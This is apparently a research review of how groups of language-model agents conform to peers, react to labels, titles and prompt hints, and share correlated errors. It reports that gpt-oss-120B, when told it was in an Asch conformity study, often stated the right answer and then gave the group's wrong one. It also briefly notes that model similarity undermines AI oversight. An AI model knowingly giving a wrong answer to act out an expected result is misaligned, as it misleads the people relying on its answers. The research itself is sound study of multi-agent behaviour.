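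The group effects shrank when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Conformity was then 6.7 per cent with no groups, 8.1 per cent with in-group peers and 5.6 per cent with out-group peers. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises both group effects, because on average neither group's rate differed detectably from the rate with no groups. But comparing the two groups directly still showed a gap of 2.4 points, which chance would produce only about once in a thousand times. With reasoning, the harm from an out-group ally did disappear on average.

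The majority was wrong in all of these tests, so less conformity always looked like an improvement. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* also tested majorities that were right. Step-by-step reasoning made the models less likely to follow unanimous peers in both cases. Harmful revision under wrong peers fell from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, and beneficial revision under right peers fell from 52.7 to 32.5 per cent.

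### Titles against headcount

A title such as "senior expert" signals competence more directly than a family name does. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* combined such titles with different patterns of agreement among peers. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions alone, then again after seeing answers from six scripted peers. The peers were all right, all wrong, or split between three who were right and three who each gave a different wrong answer. In half of the conditions, one peer also had a title, such as "team leader" or "research director".

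| | No title | One peer with a title |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision, peers split | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| Harmful revision, all peers wrong | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| Beneficial revision, peers split | 32.7% | 30.4% |
| Beneficial revision, all peers right | 51.5% | 54.0% |

A peer's title mattered far less than agreement among the peers. A title raised harmful revision by 5 points when the peers were split and 2 points when they were all wrong, compared with 47 points for unanimity. The comparison puts titles at some disadvantage, because only one peer in six had one, and a title can't add much once every peer gives the same answer. When all the peers were right, a title raised beneficial revision from 59.0 to 67.7 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B but made no real difference in Gemma 2 9B.

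In the paper's other test of titles, all the peers with titles gave one answer and all the peers without titles gave the other. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, receivers became more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 points when it was wrong. Each added title also moved one peer from the other answer to this one, so the change in headcount alone might explain the whole rise, which the paper attributes to the titles. Running the same splits without titles would show how much the titles contributed.

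### Removing "yours" and "theirs"

Many debate prompts contain a more basic label, which tells the agent which of the earlier answers was its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied what happens when this label disappears. In their main experiment, five copies of one model debate, and each copy sees the answer of one other. Two measures describe what an agent does when that answer differs from its own:

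conformity = share of cases in which the agent adopts its peer's answer

obstinacy = share of cases in which the agent repeats its own answer

The two needn't add up to 1, since an agent can also pick a different answer altogether. An agent may prefer its peer's answer because it already half believed it, or because the answer came from someone else. Choi and colleagues separate these reasons with a model in which each answer has a number of imaginary votes in the agent's mind. After a disagreement, the agent's own previous answer and its peer's answer each gain extra votes, and the agent picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Then:

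conformity − obstinacy = [(prior votes for the peer's answer − prior votes for its own) + (extra votes for the peer's − extra votes for its own)] ÷ total votes

Suppose an agent that answered A has 3 prior votes for A and 2 for B, its peer's answer. When the prompt labels the two answers, the agent adds 1 vote for its own and 3 for its peer's, so B leads by 5 votes to 4 and conformity exceeds obstinacy by 1/9. When the prompt hides whose answer is whose, the agent has no basis for treating them differently, so it adds 2 votes for each. A then leads by 5 to 4, and the difference becomes −1/9. The identity bias coefficient is the difference with labels minus the difference without them, here 2/9. It is positive when the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer and negative when they shift it towards its own.

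Choi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B on four benchmarks. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and both exceptions involved Mistral. It was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With the labels, that model adopted its peer's answer in 80.0 per cent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 per cent. Without them, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent.

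The theory predicts an even split for copies of one model, because either copy could just as easily have given either answer. Some results don't fit this prediction. On the medical questions, Llama went from favouring its peer's answer by 15.1 points to favouring its own by 15.7, so something else in the prompt may still have distinguished the two answers.

Hiding the labels generally reduced harmful influence more than helpful influence. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, wrong peers overturned right answers 64.3 per cent less often, while right peers corrected wrong answers 14.9 per cent less often.

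The extra weight on a peer's answer may not always be a bias. Equal weight is reasonable when both answers come from copies of the same model, but an agent that doesn't know this has some reason to favour its peer, whose answer might come from a better model or at least from one that makes different mistakes. Removing the labels would also remove useful information in a group where some agents are more accurate.

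### Evidence of competence or a sign of membership?

A receiver might treat a label as evidence of competence and follow a "research director" because it expects directors to be right, which is sensible if the title is deserved. Or it might treat the label as a sign of group membership and follow peers from its own group. Del Giudice and colleagues print transcripts that contain both kinds of reason. One Qwen agent voted for another, saying that "Qwen models are usually reliable", and a round later gave up the right answer for that agent's wrong one. A gpt-oss agent labeled Gemma in the prompt voted for another agent labeled Gemma as "similar to me". These stated reasons may not be the actual causes of the agents' choices.

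Changing a peer's name from Qwen to GPT doesn't show whether a Qwen receiver treats the label as evidence of competence or as a mark of membership, because it changes both the peer's reputation and whether the receiver shares its family. To separate the two, the experimenter needs to keep the peer's label fixed and change the receiver's. The peer's label should have the same effect on every receiver if it is treated as evidence of competence, but its effect should depend on whether the receiver shares it if it is treated as a mark of membership.

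Soffer and colleagues tested this with a colour swap. Across all trials, a wrong Blue majority persuaded Blue receivers in 14.1 per cent of cases and Green receivers in 2.9 per cent. A wrong Green majority persuaded Green receivers in 14.4 per cent and Blue receivers in 3.4 per cent. Neither colour was more persuasive overall, so the effect came from shared group membership.

They made the same comparison with labels that imply trustworthiness. Peers were labeled either as certified safe (for example, "safety-audited agent") or as uncertified. The prompt described the receiver as certified, described it as uncertified, or left out its status. The table gives conformity to a unanimous wrong majority, averaged over two wordings of the certificate.

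| What the prompt told the receiver about itself | Certified peers | Uncertified peers |
|---|---|---|
| It is certified | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It is not certified | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Both readings find support here. Certifying the peers raised conformity among certified and uncertified receivers alike, by 20.6 and 7.1 points respectively, or about 14 on average. Sharing the peers' status raised it by about 7 points on average. (Soffer and colleagues don't report these averages, which come from the top and bottom rows.)

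The certificate also helps to explain why an ally can increase conformity. Adding an uncertified ally with the right answer raised conformity to a certified wrong majority from 18.9 to 23.8 per cent, even when the receiver was uncertified too. In that case the ally belonged to the receiver's own group, so distrust of an outsider can't have caused the increase. The receivers seem to have treated the missing certificate as evidence against the ally's answer.

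A safety certificate is a poor test of the competence reading, however, because an agent that behaves safely may still be bad at science questions. Telling a model that it is "unaligned" could also change its general behaviour. A better test would give each group a track record, for instance by telling the receiver that Green participants have been right nine times out of ten and Blue participants five. A receiver that uses labels as evidence should then give more weight to Green answers, whatever its own colour.

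## Can the wording, the order or recognition of the experiment produce the effect?

A prompt that gives Green participants a better track record than Blue ones also gives the receiver a fairly clear hint about the result the experimenter hopes for. Such hints can produce a result without any influence from a peer. A prompt may instruct the model to behave in the way the study then reports, or describe an experiment so famous that the model can recognize it and reproduce the behavior expected of subjects. Changing one word may also affect how the model fills in details the prompt leaves out.

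### Instructions that ask for the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits experiments that use groups of language models to simulate human social behaviour. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Two of them concern hints. Minimal control means the prompt shouldn't push agents towards the expected behaviour. Unawareness means agents shouldn't be able to work out what the experiment is testing.

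The audit covered 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, judged whether the prompts steered agents towards the behaviour under study. On average, the models flagged 50.6 per cent of the studies. The share was about 40 per cent for studies of conformity and peer influence, and 75 per cent for studies of persuasion and debate.

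These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to flag personality descriptions that the human judges considered legitimate.

Rerunning the experiment without the suspect instruction gives better evidence. One study simulated the spread of fake news with a prompt saying that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same. With that instruction, 56.1 per cent of agents ended up believing the false story, compared with 32.8 per cent without it. In a version of the telephone game, the prompt told agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", and the message drifted from the original faster without that phrase.

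Instructions about tone can have a similar effect. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. On each turn, Qian instructed a model to take a friendly, neutral or hostile tone, balancing the three tones across turns. The model then rated how much it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question.

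Across six line-ups of models in Qian's experiment, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of friendly turns, 64.7 to 92.4 per cent of neutral turns and 9.5 to 19.3 per cent of hostile turns. But Qian told agents to seek common ground in friendly turns and to avoid agreeing without a substantive reason in hostile ones. Much of the difference may therefore come from agents following these instructions. Qian also used only one wording for each tone.

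In two-member debates, the agents changed their own answers in only 4.1 to 5.2 per cent of turns. Those rates pool the three tones, but each tone applied to about a third of the turns, so the rate under any one tone could be at most about 15 per cent. Tone therefore had at most a small effect on conformity in these debates if conformity is measured by changed answers, but a very large one if it is measured by expressed agreement.

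### Recognising the experiment

The six models in the PIMMUR audit also tried to identify what each study was testing from its prompts alone. They succeeded in 65.2 per cent of cases overall, and in about 84 per cent for studies of conformity and peer influence. Older models succeeded in 50.8 per cent of cases in a pilot, and *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the increase as a sign that more capable models recognise experiments more often. But the pilot used a different set of studies, so the increase could also be because the purpose of the later studies was easier to identify.

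A model that can name an experiment when asked may not be using that knowledge when it takes part. Two groups of researchers have argued over this point. In an earlier experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, pairs of agents repeatedly picked a name from a list and scored points if they matched. Whole populations came to use the same name, although each agent saw only its own games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models, most of which recognised a coordination game and the advantage of repeating a successful choice. They argue that a spontaneous convention and a remembered textbook result would produce the same observable behaviour.

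Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned all described the game as having one opponent. If agents had stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would have stayed divided. A small committed minority could also overturn an established name, which is hard to explain if agents were reproducing a memorised outcome. These are good arguments against memorisation of the outcome, though knowledge of coordination games could still have shaped each move.

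Changing whether the prompt names the experiment is a more direct test. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested three open-weight models on Asch's line task with scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Half of the prompts described it as a routine group task, and the other half as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Bose also wrote a version that replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

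| Conformity | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often stated the right answer and then said it was following the group, so it wasn't misjudging the lines. It may have recognised the experiment and acted out the expected result, or the word "conformity" in the task's name could have worked as an instruction. As Bose notes, giving the task the wrong name would help separate these explanations. If the model still conformed when told it was in a study of some other bias, the word "conformity" couldn't be the cause.

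In the columns without the name, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials, although it could probably have recognised Asch's line task unaided, since the task is in many textbooks. Either it didn't recognise the task or recognising it wasn't enough to make it conform. The result doesn't explain away conformity on harder questions, because gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors on these tasks when working alone.

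### Which results changed under the PIMMUR rules?

The PIMMUR researchers reproduced five experiments under their own rules, including the fake-news and telephone experiments. The other three mainly concerned unawareness, and their redesigns changed more than one thing at once.

One experiment tested whether agents follow the theory that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompt listed who liked whom, and 60.7 per cent of groups of three ended in a pattern that fits the theory. In the redesign, agents had to infer friendships from conversation, and the share fell to 34.4 per cent. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the whole gap to the agents' awareness of the theory. But its step-by-step test shows a drop of 14 points after the researchers gave agents varied profiles, and 26 points after they hid the theory. If those steps were cumulative, as the figures suggest, hiding the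 theory accounts for about 12 points. Awareness may explain even less than that, because befriending an enemy's enemy is harder when agents have to infer who that is.

Another experiment tested whether agents follow the group. When the researchers replaced a line stating how many agents had chosen each option with a round-table discussion, agents changed their answers less often. The odds of a change were about 1.5 times as high with the headcount. The difference could be because the agents no longer recognised the experiment in its new form, or because a headcount is clearer than a conversation.

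The fifth result, from a simulation of a growing social network, held under both designs. A few agents collected far more friends than the rest, and the two distributions of friend counts were statistically indistinguishable.

### Assumptions that the prompt never mentions

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, prompted GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the usual price. They also had it fill in details that the prompt had left out, including the price the shopper paid last time and the price of a competing product. Both rose with the stated price, although an experiment on price is supposed to hold them constant.

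As a result, the model's purchases made little sense. Among 991 people who answered a similar survey, demand fell as the price rose, but the model's demand first rose with the price and then fell.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity, which they write in the notation of causal inference:

P(purchase | do(price)) ≠ P(purchase | price)

The chance that a shopper buys a product at a given price can depend on whether an experimenter set that price or the shopper happened to find it, because a price found in a shop is also evidence about the shop and the competition. A prompt that only states the price could describe either situation, and models learn mostly from text about prices that shoppers happen to find.

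The label "a larger model" could cause the same trouble in an experiment on peers. It may raise the receiver's trust in the peer, which is what the experimenter wants to study. But people usually call in a larger model when a question is hard, so the label may also make the receiver less sure of its own answer. Suppose that the receiver favours A, its peer says B, and the receiver follows Bayes' rule, dividing its odds on A by the odds that the peer is right (the numbers are invented):

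| What the receiver assumes | Its odds on A before | Odds that the peer is right | Its odds on A afterwards | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer described as "a model" | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | A |
| "A larger model", so the peer is more reliable | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | B |
| "A larger model", so the question is harder | 2.33 | 3 | 0.78 | B |

The receiver switches answers in both of the last two rows, but in the last row it trusts the peer no more than before. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by announcing that a larger model will also answer, then recording the receiver's answer and confidence before showing it the peer's answer. If the receiver is already less confident at that stage than it is without the announcement, the label has changed how the receiver assesses the question.

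The experimenter could also add that the larger model answers every question, easy or hard. But stating an assumption draws attention to it. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competing product's price in the prompt, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers are far less rigid.

Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random worked better. It reduced prediction error by between 1 and more than 60 per cent for every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what customers would do, which may account for some of the improvement.

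This advice and the unawareness principle, which would keep the design hidden, suit different tasks, though they seem to conflict. A model that predicts other people's choices can benefit from knowing the design. But a receiver in a conformity experiment is itself the subject, and telling it that the words "a larger model" were assigned at random would amount to telling it to ignore them.

### A shared liking for red

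A preference for a particular label can also be mistaken for coordination. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 copies of a model in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Agents earned money only if all of them agreed. Half earned slightly more if the group chose red, and half if it chose blue.

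When agents could message their neighbours, Llama 3 8B agents formed larger single-colour groups than agents choosing at random would have. But the largest groups in those games were all red, so their size may not show successful coordination. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model may prefer red and that its agents passed this preference on in their messages.

The agents may not have needed the messages to agree. If each of 36 agents chose red 75 per cent of the time and ignored everyone else, 27 of them would be on red in an average round. At 95 per cent, all 36 would match in about one round in six, so a 50-round game would almost certainly end in apparent consensus. Llama 3 8B's preference can't have been that strong, since it reached full consensus in only 10 of 360 games. The rate at which the model picks red when it has no neighbours would be a fairer baseline than random choice.

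Testing agents individually may still miss a preference that develops in a group. In their naming experiments, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations favoured certain names even when individual agents showed no preference between them.

Jones and colleagues found another confound in their own prompts. Agents that could message only their neighbours had two ways to send a message, while agents that could message the whole network had one. When the researchers added the extra option to the whole-network version, Mistral Large's agents reached consensus in 13 of 30 games, down from 28. When they removed it from the neighbours-only version, consensus stayed at zero. The extra option therefore makes consensus less likely, but it doesn't explain why agents that could message only their neighbours failed to reach it.

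### What counterbalancing can cancel

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured how much such details matter. They showed a 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. Because they had drawn the sets at random, each of the two positions should have been chosen about half the time overall. GPT-4 picked whichever of those two sets came first in 63 per cent of cases. With the most biased prompt, it picked the set that was both first and labelled B in 92 per cent of cases.

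The order of the options and their labels are separate causes, and an experimenter can cross them. With France and Japan as the options, there are four arrangements:

| First option | Second option | Choice if the model always picks the first | Choice if it always picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: France | C: Japan | France | France |
| C: France | B: Japan | France | Japan |
| B: Japan | C: France | Japan | Japan |
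| C: Japan | B: France | Japan | France |

Either habit gives each country two wins, so neither gains an advantage. The first and third rows alone would also prevent an advantage, but they couldn't show which habit the model has. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* uses the first three arrangements to test Llama 2 7B on moral dilemmas.

Rotating the speakers does not fully balance their order. With peers X, Y and Z, rotation gives XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each peer speaks once in each position, but Y comes straight after X in two of the three orders, and X never comes straight after Y. If peers react to the previous speaker, balancing the order requires all six possible orders.

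Names also need rotating. In the original version of the network experiment, the researchers had to shuffle the agents' names because the model chose some names as friends more often than others. Even when agents saw only names and no information about popularity, a few agents collected far more friends than the rest. That pattern looks just like popular agents attracting more friends because they are popular, which is the effect the simulation was meant to find.

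Brucks and Toubia also told GPT-4 that the order and labels were random. This made almost no difference, and Llama 3.1 began to favour the second option. The habit of picking the first option may not come from an assumption that such a statement could correct. Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions of the prompt worked, and an arbitrary set then won 50 per cent of the time for both models. Random choice would also give 50 per cent, so Brucks and Toubia checked accuracy separately, using a measure of word similarity, and found that it had improved too.

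### What it leaves in place

Counterbalancing can't remove an influence that is present in every condition. If every prompt includes a statement that this is the Asch experiment, rotating names and options won't show how much of the conformity depends on that statement. Likewise, in the consensus game, swapping which agents earn more from red wouldn't change the size of the groups, because red attracts agents either way and the score depends only on group size. Swapping colours helps when one colour stands for the insiders and the other for the outsiders, because a preference for red then favours each side in turn. Swapping seats in bargaining helps for the same reason.

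Averages can also hide interactions. GPT-4 chose the first option 54 per cent of the time when the options were labelled with letters and 73 per cent when they were labelled with symbols, so the average of 63 per cent describes neither case. Symbols reduced the preference for particular labels but strengthened the preference for the first position.

Added wording can sometimes reverse an effect. Bose also gave gpt-oss-120B choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, described as either gains or losses, and told it that the study was about framing. The model chose the sure outcome 62 points more often for gains than for losses. With an added sentence describing the agent as sceptical and independent-minded, it chose the sure outcome 32 points less often for gains than for losses. The average of the two, 15 points, would wrongly suggest a weak effect in the usual direction.

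The remedy is to report the separate results as well as the average. Crainic, Yee and Koh do this on a large scale for simulated surveys in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They list many defensible versions of a prompt, run them on six models and calculate how much of the variation in the answers comes from each choice, such as the persona or the framing.

### Real systems carry hints too

Removing every hint could leave an experiment that resembles no system anyone would build, since a company may well call one agent "senior reviewer", tell another to criticise its work and show each who wrote what. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how machine groups behave in their own right, because they make no claim about people.

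A builder who wants to know how often a reviewer will overturn a right answer should test the real prompt, with its names and roles. Explaining the result by the reviewer's ability, or expecting it to hold under another prompt, requires testing a second version without the title, and perhaps a third without the instruction to criticise. Hardly any working system would include the name of a famous experiment, so an effect that appears only with that name is unlikely to matter in practice, whether the study is about people or machines.

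The stripped version isn't a neutral baseline either. A receiver told nothing about its peers may still respond as if, for instance, they were human. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of adding the hints to one particular plain prompt, and that effect could differ with a different plain prompt.

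## How much do copies of one model agree without influencing each other?

Removing every label and hint from a prompt doesn't rule out one explanation from the opening example, that the receiver and its peer leaned towards the same answer from the start. Copies of one model are the extreme case because each copy has the same chance of giving a particular answer to the same prompt. They can therefore agree very often without seeing each other's work.

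Suppose a model answers a four-option question with A 20 per cent of the time, B 70 per cent, C 6 per cent and D 4 per cent, and the correct answer is A. Two copies that never communicate will give the same answer about 54 per cent of the time. When both are wrong, they will give the same wrong answer 77 per cent of the time, because each copy draws its answer separately from the same distribution, which heavily favours B.

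Copies can also reach agreement over time without contact. Batra and colleagues followed groups of three copies for twelve rounds on questions where the copies' first answers differed. By the last round, 94 to 99 per cent of the debating groups were unanimous, but so were about 36 per cent of the groups whose members only reconsidered their own answers. The evidence for influence is therefore the gap between the two conditions, since copies can become unanimous without influencing each other.

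The direction of the change can also mislead. When groups that had split two to one became unanimous after debate, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would copies drifting back to the model's most frequent answer, which is likely to be the majority's answer too.

### Agreement between models that never met

Different models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an early study, measured this using answers that two public leaderboards had collected from over 350 models. Each model had answered alone.

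| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

(The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.)

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions, so counting all agreement would make them look like near copies.

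After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers. On Helm, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair (calculated from the published regression). Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

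Models can share ordinary errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes science questions on which four models separately reached the same wrong answer. In one case, all four gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. The models had followed the same convention, and it is debatable whether that was an error. In another case, all four set up a rotation problem in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The overlap can be even larger in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

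The random rate is an easy baseline to exceed because it assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Models also tend to favour certain option positions, which would make two of them agree on wrong answers regardless of the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore compares real pairs with shuffled pairs that preserve how often each model wrongly picks each letter. It concludes that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models do share some confident errors, but the comparison covers only 46 questions, and in one pairing both models were wrong on just 12. Shuffling also can't remove the effect of a question with one very tempting wrong option.

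### What joint errors leave out

Looking only at joint errors hides how often two models fail together in the first place. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities:

joint failure = P(both models wrong | at least one wrong)

error agreement = P(same wrong answer | both models wrong)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions and at least one is wrong on 36 per cent, so joint failure is 4/36, or 11 per cent. If they fail on exactly the same questions, joint failure is 100 per cent. Error agreement could be 60 per cent in both cases, but the second model would be a useful check on the first only in the first case.

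A single score can take in both. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 80 per cent accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a CAPA of 0.28.

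An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities, so it treats a model split 51 to 49 between two options as nearly the same as one split 49 to 51.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 open-weight models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models were more alike. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Tempting wrong options could still contribute to it, because the expected agreement assumes there are none.

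The trend may have continued. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two models from 2026. But its 2024 sample has no frontier models and half of its 2026 sample is frontier models, so either date or capability could explain the rise. The models' agreement with human readers also rose by a similar factor. When frontier models graded other models' answers in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), their errors correlated about as much across providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40).

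### How many agents is a group of copies worth?

If agents share errors, adding another one brings less new information than the headcount suggests. The effective number of agents puts a figure on this. Suppose each of N agents makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the average error combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

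variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

The average of n independent errors would have variance σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number of agents = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The group counts as N independent agents when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. The effective number of agents never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however many join. The table applies the formula to correlations from two studies published in 2026.

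| Agents | Rho | Ten agents | Thirty agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-market study, same model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Prediction-market study, different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Fermi-estimation study, same model | 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fermi-estimation study, different models | 0.591 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In a prediction market, traders bet on an answer and the price reflects their combined belief. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues tested small models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM, with 7 to 9 billion parameters). Each model chose between a true and a false answer to questions about popular misconceptions. Rho is the correlation between two agents' records of right and wrong answers. The researchers measured the rho values of 0.68 and 0.40 on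 agents that worked separately, so no agent could have influenced another.

They also ran markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded in turn and could see the current price. The copies' errors correlated at between 0.64 and 0.68, not much above the 0.59 for the same model run separately, so most of the correlation did not depend on the market. Accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent with 5 to 40 traders, while a single copy scored 70.2 per cent.

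Training seems to affect how lopsided a model's answers are. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer. Rho rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 had the opposite effect, lowering rho for Llama from 0.85 to 0.54. These figures may all be unusually high, since questions about misconceptions tend to produce shared mistakes.

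### What the correlation between copies measures

It is tempting to read a rho of 0.68 as a sign that the agents are somehow connected. For copies that answer separately, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a formula that shows otherwise:

ρ = variance of the success rate across questions ÷ [average success rate × (1 − average success rate)]

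Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. Its success rate averages 0.5 and has a variance of 0.16, so rho is 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64. The correlation exists only because the success rate differs between questions. If the model had a 50 per cent chance on every question in another test, rho for the same copies would be 0.

This also explains why voting among copies improves accuracy so little. If the model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, adding copies makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With two options, a vote among three copies raises a 60 per cent chance of being right to 65 per cent, but lowers a 40 per cent chance to 35 per cent.

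Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of maths, science and knowledge questions. Increasing the group from 2 to 30 copies raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. They could predict that accuracy to within half a point on average by drawing answers at random from each model's distribution on each question, without assuming any interaction. Eleven of the models had to answer before giving reasons. The two that reasoned first had a lower average rho (0.66 against 0.81) and gained more from voting, with thirty copies scoring 7.2 and 2.8 points higher than one, presumably because different lines of reasoning led to different answers.

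### Telling shared errors from communication

A Fermi problem asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to know exactly. Because the answers are numbers, researchers can split each error into parts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did so with 2.51 million answers that 15 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) gave to 529 problems before any communication. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1:

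error of one answer = model's overall bias + model's typical deviation on this problem + residual

Every copy of a model has the same first two terms, and only the residual differs from one answer to the next. Rho is the share of the variance that comes from the second term:

ρ = variance of the problem-level deviation ÷ (variance of the problem-level deviation + variance of the residual)

The median rho was 0.906, so thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7 per cent compared with a single copy. If each model's answers had scattered around the truth on every problem, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

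The residuals show whether the copies shared anything beyond the problem. Within a group, two copies' residuals correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. So once the problem is fixed, one copy's error barely predicts another's, as expected of separate draws. The 0.906 measures errors that all copies make on the same problems, which require no communication.

This check works only if the groups received the same prompt. Some models had been run with two versions of the prompt, and when Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this, the residuals of groupmates correlated at up to 0.65. Copies in the same group resembled each other because they had received the same version, but the resemblance could easily have been mistaken for an effect of communication.

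Real communication also had a visible effect on the residuals. After two rounds of reading one another's answers, the spread within groups of five had fallen by 93 per cent, but the variance of the problem-level deviation had changed by only 0.9 per cent, so the copies had converged on roughly the same wrong numbers. In a second set of runs, some copies revised without seeing peers' answers. Their spread grew from 0.221 to 0.427 orders of magnitude, while the spread of copies with peers shrank to 0.048. Reading peers' answers therefore caused the convergence but not the small gain in accuracy, since the error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude without peers and by 0.021 with them.

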